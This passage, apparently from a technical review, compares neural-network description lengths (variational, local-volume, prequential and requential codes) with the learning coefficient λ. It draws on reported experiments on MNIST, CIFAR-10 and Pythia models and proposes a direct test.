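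The number of bits needed to send the centre can also change during training, because weights grow or shrink and move away from their initial values. Two checkpoints with the same λ̂ at every temperature could therefore have very different total code lengths. Comparing networks by the integral is fair only if their centres take about the same number of bits to send.

### Measured variational code lengths

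Hinton and van Camp tested their method on a network with 521 weights, trained on only 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of certain peptide molecules. Its squared error on new molecules was 28.6% of the error from always guessing the average. The same network without any penalty on the weights reached 96.7%. However, a different solution, which ignored the inputs and always guessed the average, had the shortest total description. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. The second possibility fits the later theory, because a factorized code uses more bits than necessary for weights that work together, which biases the method against using them.

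*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* measured variational codes for the labels of two standard image datasets, assuming the receiver already has the images. Q was a factorized Gaussian. Blier and Ollivier set the prior's standard deviation to 0.05 to make the codes as short as possible.

| Dataset | Labels | Sent without a model | Best variational code | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
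| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 199 kilobits | 22.2 or 24.1 kilobits | 98.2% or 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 166 kilobits | 89.0 kilobits | 66.5% or 61.6% |

Where the table has two figures, both come from the paper. These lengths include the weights. Sending the weights of a standard MNIST network as 32-bit numbers would take more than 8.6 million bits.

In another experiment, Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST. The total code length was below 199 kilobits, with about half of it in the weights. The network has about 240,000 weights, so each took less than half a bit on average. In a regular model, the term (d/2) log n alone would be about 8 bits per weight, or 1.9 million bits. So even a factorized Gaussian can save many bits on weights that hardly matter. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the information in the weights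 fell to zero and the code saved nothing.

Still, the variational codes were much longer than the online codes Blier and Ollivier found for the same labels, and the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and classified less accurately than ordinary ones. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may have been imperfect, that the factorized Gaussian may be too far from the posterior, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long. The tanh and matrix examples show that the mismatch between the Gaussian and the posterior can be severe, but nobody has measured how much of the excess code length it explains on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

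### Local volume as a code length

Q can also be a non-Gaussian distribution, such as the prior restricted to a region around the trained weights. The code length of the weights is then minus the logarithm of that region's prior probability. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates this probability, using the distribution of initial weights as the prior. The region consists of weights whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average, and the same must hold at every point on the straight line between them and the trained weights.

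The method picks random directions from the trained weights and searches along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the threshold. If we ignore the shape of the prior, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d, where d is the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to this average. The volume therefore depends mostly on rare long directions, which random sampling almost always misses. Sampling more often along directions that look flat according to statistics that the Adam optimizer keeps during training raises the estimates considerably, but they remain lower bounds on the volume, so the corresponding code lengths are upper bounds.

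For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability of one in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. That is more than the 32 bits it takes to store a weight at full precision. Underestimating the volume inflates the figure, and so does the prior, which gives very low probability to weights that have grown well beyond their initial size. The figure is a poor code length, but it may still be useful for comparing checkpoints. The estimated volume dropped rapidly early in training and then shrank smoothly, so the description got longer. This agrees with the rise of λ̂ in most Pythia models, but training time could explain the agreement, as it could in the rounding experiments.

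The way the volume estimates vary with the threshold also doesn't fit a low λ. In Pythia, the logarithm of the volume rose with the logarithm of the threshold at a slope of about d/2, the value for a regular model. The paper attributes this to using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or to the prior, which limits how far flat directions extend. The sampling method could also produce this slope by itself. Suppose half of all directions are perfectly flat, so the true slope is d/4. Almost every random direction still has a component along the curved half, so r grows as the square root of the threshold and r^d grows with slope d/2. The method would then give d/2 whatever the true coefficient is, and differences between checkpoints would mostly reflect curvature and weight size.

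A comparison on CIFAR-10 comes closer to testing networks with the same loss. The paper trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One had an additional training objective that rewarded bad predictions on a separate "poison" set, so it still fitted the training images but generalized worse. By the end of training, this poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume and hence the longer description. Its volume had been the larger one until around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged strongly.

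Neither the paper nor Blier and Ollivier estimated LLCs, and Wei and Lau compared their variational codes only with theoretical values of λ. We therefore don't know whether λ̂ would rank the two image classifiers in the same order as their volumes do, or whether that order would reverse at the same step.

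## Do online code lengths follow the coefficient?

Online codes never send weights, so they need neither a rounding grid nor a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. With an ideal Bayesian predictor, an online code's excess length, meaning its length beyond the minimum needed to encode the data, grows as λ log n. No theorem extends this to networks trained by gradient descent. The loss curves of language models suggest that their excess length grows much faster than log n over the dataset sizes in use.

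### Sending the labels in blocks

Suppose that the receiver already has the images in a dataset and needs only the labels. A prequential code then works as follows.

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels with a code that treats every class as equally likely.
3. Both sides train a network on all the labels sent so far. They share the seed, so they get identical weights.
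4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this network.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* doubled the amount of data between stages because retraining after every label would take too long. On MNIST, the uniform code encoded the first 8 labels, and 13 networks, trained on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 labels, encoded the rest. A network with eight convolutional layers encoded all 60,000 labels in 4.10 kilobits, which is 2.1% of the 199 kilobits they take without a model and less than a fifth as long as the best variational code. The network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

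The message has no separate part for the model. But once the receiver has all the labels, it can train on the full dataset and obtain the final weights w*. A receiver who had those weights from the start would have needed fewer bits for the labels. The prequential regret R is the difference:

R = (prequential length) − Σ −log2 p_w*(y_i | x_i).

Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as how much information the trained weights contain about the data. If the final MNIST network fits its training labels almost perfectly, nearly all of the 4.10 kilobits is regret.

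### The ideal learning curve

A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all weight settings, giving more weight to those that have fitted the data so far. If the sender encodes each label with this average, the successive probabilities multiply to the marginal likelihood of the whole dataset, so the online code is exactly as long as the ideal bits-back code. On average it exceeds a code built on the true distribution by λ ln n nats, plus smaller terms. If those terms change slowly enough to ignore, the excess loss on the data point after the k-th is the increase in this total:

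λ ln(k + 1) − λ ln k ≈ λ/k.

In a regular model with d weights this is d/(2k). Adding up λ/k over n data points gives λ ln n again.

The λ/k rate can't hold from the first data point. With λ = 100, it would give an excess of 100 nats on that point, while a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 nats. The total at one dataset size is therefore weak evidence about λ, and the growth of the total at large n is much stronger evidence.

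The regret also differs slightly because it subtracts the loss of the final weights on the data they were fitted to. Fitted weights have a lower loss on their own training data than the true distribution does. In a regular model this advantage is about d/2 nats however large the dataset, so the regret still grows as λ ln n. If a network memorizes noise in the labels, the advantage grows with every label, and the regret then grows in proportion to n.

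### Learning curves that follow a power law

The table compares the ideal curve for λ = 100 with a curve whose excess loss falls as 1/√k. The totals are in nats.

| Data points n | Total if the excess loss is 100/k | Total if the excess loss is k^(−1/2) | Slope of the second total against ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 921 | 200 | 100 |
| 10^6 | 1,382 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^8 | 1,842 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

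Going from a million to a hundred million data points adds a third to the first total and multiplies the second by ten. The slope against ln n is λ everywhere on the first curve but √n on the second, so no single λ fits the whole second curve. A researcher who fitted λ ln n to it would find λ = 100 near ten thousand data points and λ = 10,000 near a hundred million.

These totals count the excess over the loss that the learner approaches in the limit. Counting only the excess over the loss after n points lowers the first total by 100 and halves the second, but doesn't change how fast either grows.

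Language models resemble the second curve. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, describe the loss after a single pass through the data as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a model of fixed size, the summed excess over the final loss is then proportional to D^(1−β). The best use of a given amount of computing power keeps D at about 20 tokens per weight, so along that path the sum grows as N^(1−β). With β = 1/2, for illustration, a model with 100 times as many weights would absorb only ten times as much information. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* likewise concludes that the information content of a model grows more slowly than its size. A regular model would behave very differently, since its (d/2)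 ln n grows slightly faster than the number of weights.

A network with a fixed λ can still show a power law. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule that saves bits on a small fraction of inputs improves the average loss only in proportion to that fraction. Suppose a network has to learn many such rules, each controlled by one weight. A rule that matters for one input in a million adds almost nothing to the slope until the learner has seen about a million inputs. After that it adds 1/2, like any other curved direction. If the number of rules learned by point k grows as √k, the slope does too, even though the true λ is fixed at half the total number of rules.

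For a network with a billion weights, λ can be as high as 500 million, and a slope of √k would not reach that value until k = 2.5 × 10^17. A power law over existing datasets is therefore compatible with a finite λ, but it means the datasets are too small for λ to determine the regret. The LLC estimates have a similar problem, since Ji and colleagues' quadratic estimates for Pythia-1B didn't level off as nβ/γ grew.

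### A whole training procedure and a single endpoint

Gradient descent produces one set of weights at each stage rather than an average over all possible sets. Those weights depend on the initialization, the learning rate and the stopping time. The prequential length adds up the prediction losses of the networks from every stage, whereas λ describes only the neighbourhood of the final network's weights.

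A result on CIFAR-10 shows how far an online code length can differ from what the coefficient predicts. Blier and Ollivier encoded the dataset's 50,000 labels in 45.3 kilobits with a convolutional network that reached 93.3% test accuracy. Much of that length came from early stages, when a large network trained on few images assigns high probability to wrong labels. The code's running total fell below that of the uniform code only after 5,000 images, although its length per label had done so after about 1,000. When they let the sender choose the best number of training epochs, up to ten, for each block and transmit that choice, the total fell to 34.9 kilobits.

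If every stage starts from fresh weights, the choices in the early stages don't affect the final network, so λ is the same under both codes. Interpreting the saving of 10.4 kilobits as a change in λ log2 n would wrongly imply that λ had fallen by about 670.

Extra epochs on the full dataset may move the network to a solution with a different λ, but they don't change the prequential length, because the receiver already has all the labels. They change the regret only through the final training loss. Donoway and colleagues note that a more aggressive learning rate may reach a lower test loss and still give a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. They recommend keeping the training algorithm fixed when comparing code lengths.

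In-context learning is an extreme case because a sequence model reads labelled examples in its input and predicts the next label without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that the summed loss of these predictions is exactly a prequential code length. This length varies between tasks, but an LLC estimated at the fixed weights on the model's training loss is one number for all tasks, so it can't account for the differences.

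Elmoznino and colleagues also point out that a complete description of the data has to include the learning algorithm. A pretrained learner can have a short online code because it already contains much of what the task requires. Comparing regrets is fair only if describing each learner takes about the same number of bits.

### Subtracting the test loss

Donoway and colleagues study excess description length, which is the prequential length minus n times the final network's loss on new data. Regret subtracts the loss on the training data instead. The two are close unless the network predicts new data much worse than its training data, as happens when it has memorized the training data.

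Random labels show how regret differs from excess description length. Encoding 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least 166 kilobits on average. A network that memorizes them ends with a training loss near zero, so its regret is at least about 166 kilobits. Donoway and colleagues show that its excess description length is about zero in expectation, because nothing it has learned helps it predict new labels. Excess description length can be negative if training continues long enough to worsen predictions on new data.

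Researchers estimate λ for memorizing networks on the training loss, which reflects memorized labels, so regret matches those estimates more closely than excess description length does. During grokking, the excess description length should rise while λ̂ falls, since the test loss drops after the network has been trained on all the labels. Sampling error is also a problem. With λ = 100 and a million data points, λ ln n is only 0.0014 nats per data point, so the measured test loss would have to be accurate to well below a thousandth of a nat.

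### A theorem about regret

Yang and colleagues prove that regret bounds one kind of description length for the weights. Let X be the training images, Y their labels and w the trained weights. Averaged over datasets and over the randomness in training,

E[R] ≥ I(Y; w | X) + E[ KL(P ‖ Q) ].

P is the true distribution of the labels, and Q is the distribution the online code assigns to them. The mutual information I(Y; w | X) is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the labels when the weights are known. It is also the net bits-back length of the weights when the prior is the distribution of weights that training would produce if the labels of the same images were redrawn from P.

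The theorem requires the trained network to give its training labels a probability of at least T(Y | X, w), which is the probability of the labels Y given that training on the images X produced the weights w. This condition fails if the network fits its labels badly. It can also fail under strong memorization, when the weights almost identify the labels and T is close to one. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because T has no known formula.

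Under the condition, R is at least log T(Y | X, w) − log Q(Y | X). By Bayes' rule, T(Y | X, w) divided by P(Y | X) equals the probability of w given the images and labels, divided by the probability of w given the images alone. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the two terms of the theorem.

The bounded description length, I(Y; w | X), can be much smaller than the online code length because it can't exceed the uncertainty in the labels once the inputs are known. Suppose that 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images are ambiguous between two equally likely labels and that each of the rest has only one possible label. Then I(Y; w | X) is at most 500 bits, while the online code takes tens of thousands. In modular addition, the inputs determine the labels completely, so I(Y; w | X) is zero whether the network has memorized its training pairs or learned the rule. The condition then requires the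 network to give its training labels a probability of exactly one.

This is because the prior already reflects the true relation between images and labels, while the sender of an ordinary weight code has to choose a prior without knowing that relation. The prior also reflects which weights training tends to reach rather than how much volume surrounds them, so the theorem does not link regret to λ.

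Yang and colleagues derive a bound on test error for deterministic training, but it allows every test prediction to be wrong, whatever the regret. To account for the random choice of training set, they also encode the split into m training and n test examples, which divides a probability threshold by the number of possible splits. If a labelling is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, a random split separates its right and wrong answers this way with probability one over the number of splits. This is always above the threshold, so the bound does not rule the labelling out.

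### Regret and the generalization gap

The same paper compares regret with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance. The 540 CIFAR-10 networks cover every combination of three ResNet depths, three weight decay settings, three batch sizes, four seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. Yang and colleagues divided each subset into up to 40 blocks of increasing size and started each stage from the weights of the previous one. They calculated the correlations for the networks with training accuracy above 85%.

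| Correlation with the generalization gap | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, Pearson | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Regret, Spearman (ranks) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Regret, Kendall (ranks) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Earlier estimate of information in the weights, Pearson | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The CIFAR-100 experiment used 99 networks trained on all 50,000 images, varying the depth from 18 to 152 layers and, at a depth of 34, the weight decay and dropout. The Pearson correlations were again above 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, and these had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels, which violates the theorem's condition.

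Much of this agreement follows from how the two quantities are defined. The gap in loss is the final network's loss on unseen images minus its training loss. Regret per image is the average loss of successive networks on images they have not yet trained on, minus the same training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on about 88% of the images encoded the last block, which held the other 12%. Networks trained on more than 40% of the data encoded at least half of the images. Most of the regret therefore comes from networks much like the final one, so it would track the gap even if it were unrelated to the description length of the weights.

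Regret and λ̂ would probably correlate across these networks as well. In Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, settings that lowered λ̂, such as smaller batches, also raised test accuracy. But two quantities that both follow generalization will correlate even if they don't measure the length of the same code.

### Which feature a network learns

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test regret more stringently by using it to predict what a network will learn. Their networks classify coloured handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the answer, apart from some added noise. The colour also correlates with the answer and is easier to learn. In some experiments the images also carry a small watermark, which is highly predictive but requires the network to learn a whole set of patterns.

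For each feature, they trained networks on data with all the other features shuffled, and used the summed excess loss as the length C of a model that relies on that feature alone. With N training examples and a test loss of L bits per label, the total description length is C + NL bits. The network should switch from one feature to another at the dataset size where the two features' totals are equal.

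Marty and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the full images at many dataset sizes and recorded the size at which the network's main feature changed. As they varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted switch is sudden, but real networks switch gradually and use both features for a while.

This is good evidence that summed excess loss matters for what networks learn. It is weaker evidence that the sum measures a description length of the weights, because a feature has a large summed excess loss exactly when networks need many examples to learn it. The prediction is then partly that networks start to use a feature once they have enough examples to learn it.

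The calculation has the same form as comparing nL + λ log n for two solutions, with C in place of λ log n. As the dataset grows, training can move to solutions with lower loss and higher λ, and each move increases the slope of the regret. A power law can also arise this way, even if no single solution follows one. Estimating λ̂ for the single-feature networks would show whether λ̂ log N predicts the switches as well as C does.

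### Epiplexity and an explicit code

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area under the loss curve above the final loss to measure the learnable structure in a dataset. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the length of the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures whatever looks random to an observer with limited computing power.

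An experiment with cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, illustrates the distinction. Language models trained to predict the result of 48 updates learned one rule quickly and made no progress on another, so the area under the curve was small for both rules. On a third rule the loss fell slowly for a long time, so the area was large.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also explains why this area isn't a valid length for the model. The prequential code gives an upper bound on the shortest description of the data and model together, and the final network gives one on the shortest description of the data given the model. Subtracting one upper bound from another need not give an upper bound. If the shortest lengths are 900 and 500 bits, the model accounts for 400 bits, but codes of 1,000 and 800 bits would suggest only 200. The argument behind the subtraction also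 doesn't guarantee that any program of the resulting length runs within the time limit. The theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't remove these objections, since it concerns a different description length and holds only under its own condition.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a code that describes the model alone. A student network generates candidate batches of training data with a random number generator that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses a teacher network, which the receiver doesn't need, to choose among the candidates so that the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits the position of the accepted batch, and both sides train the student on that batch. Each step takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it takes almost none when they agree.

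For transformers with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data, the code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Its total length was also well below the regret. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter codes, even as the number of weights rose by two orders of magnitude. For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the code took about 1 bit per weight, and this figure fell as a power of model size. These results from an explicit code support the earlier paper's finding of sublinear growth, which relied on the prequential difference.

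At 1 bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes a billion bits to encode. If that length equaled λ log2 n, where n is the model's 20 billion training tokens, λ would be about 29 million. The estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since the code may be far longer than necessary, but λ̂ at the Pythia settings can't be used to calculate this code's length from log2 n.

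The code also grows with every training step. Qiu and colleagues note that it still includes things the model learned early and may have since forgotten. If λ̂ falls late in training, the code length cannot fall with it.

### Measuring both on the same networks

These studies compare online code lengths with generalization, feature choice, model size and properties of datasets. A direct test would measure regret and λ̂ on the same networks, and it should begin with networks to which the theory applies. Deep linear networks are suitable because their coefficients are known and researchers can generate data from a distribution the network represents exactly. For each of several known values of λ, researchers would run two online codes on the same data. One would average predictions over posterior samples, and the other would use networks trained by gradient descent.

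The regret's growth is more informative than its total. If λ = 100, doubling the dataset from one to two million points should add 69 nats to the regret, whereas on the k^(−1/2) curve it would add 828. If the Bayesian code adds λ ln 2 per doubling and the trained networks add more, the difference comes from the training procedure.

The CIFAR-10 design of Yang and colleagues could provide the second stage, with two changes. Researchers should train from fresh weights on each prefix of the data, so that the endpoints are independent. They should also estimate λ̂ from the training loss at each endpoint, using several values of nβ, since an estimate at a single low value may reflect only curvature. They could then test whether λ̂ predicts the growth in regret among networks with the same generalization gap and a similar Hessian trace.

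A control would be to encode the same labels again with a free choice of epochs at each stage. The final networks and their λ̂ would stay the same, so any change in regret would measure how much of it comes from the earlier stages of training.
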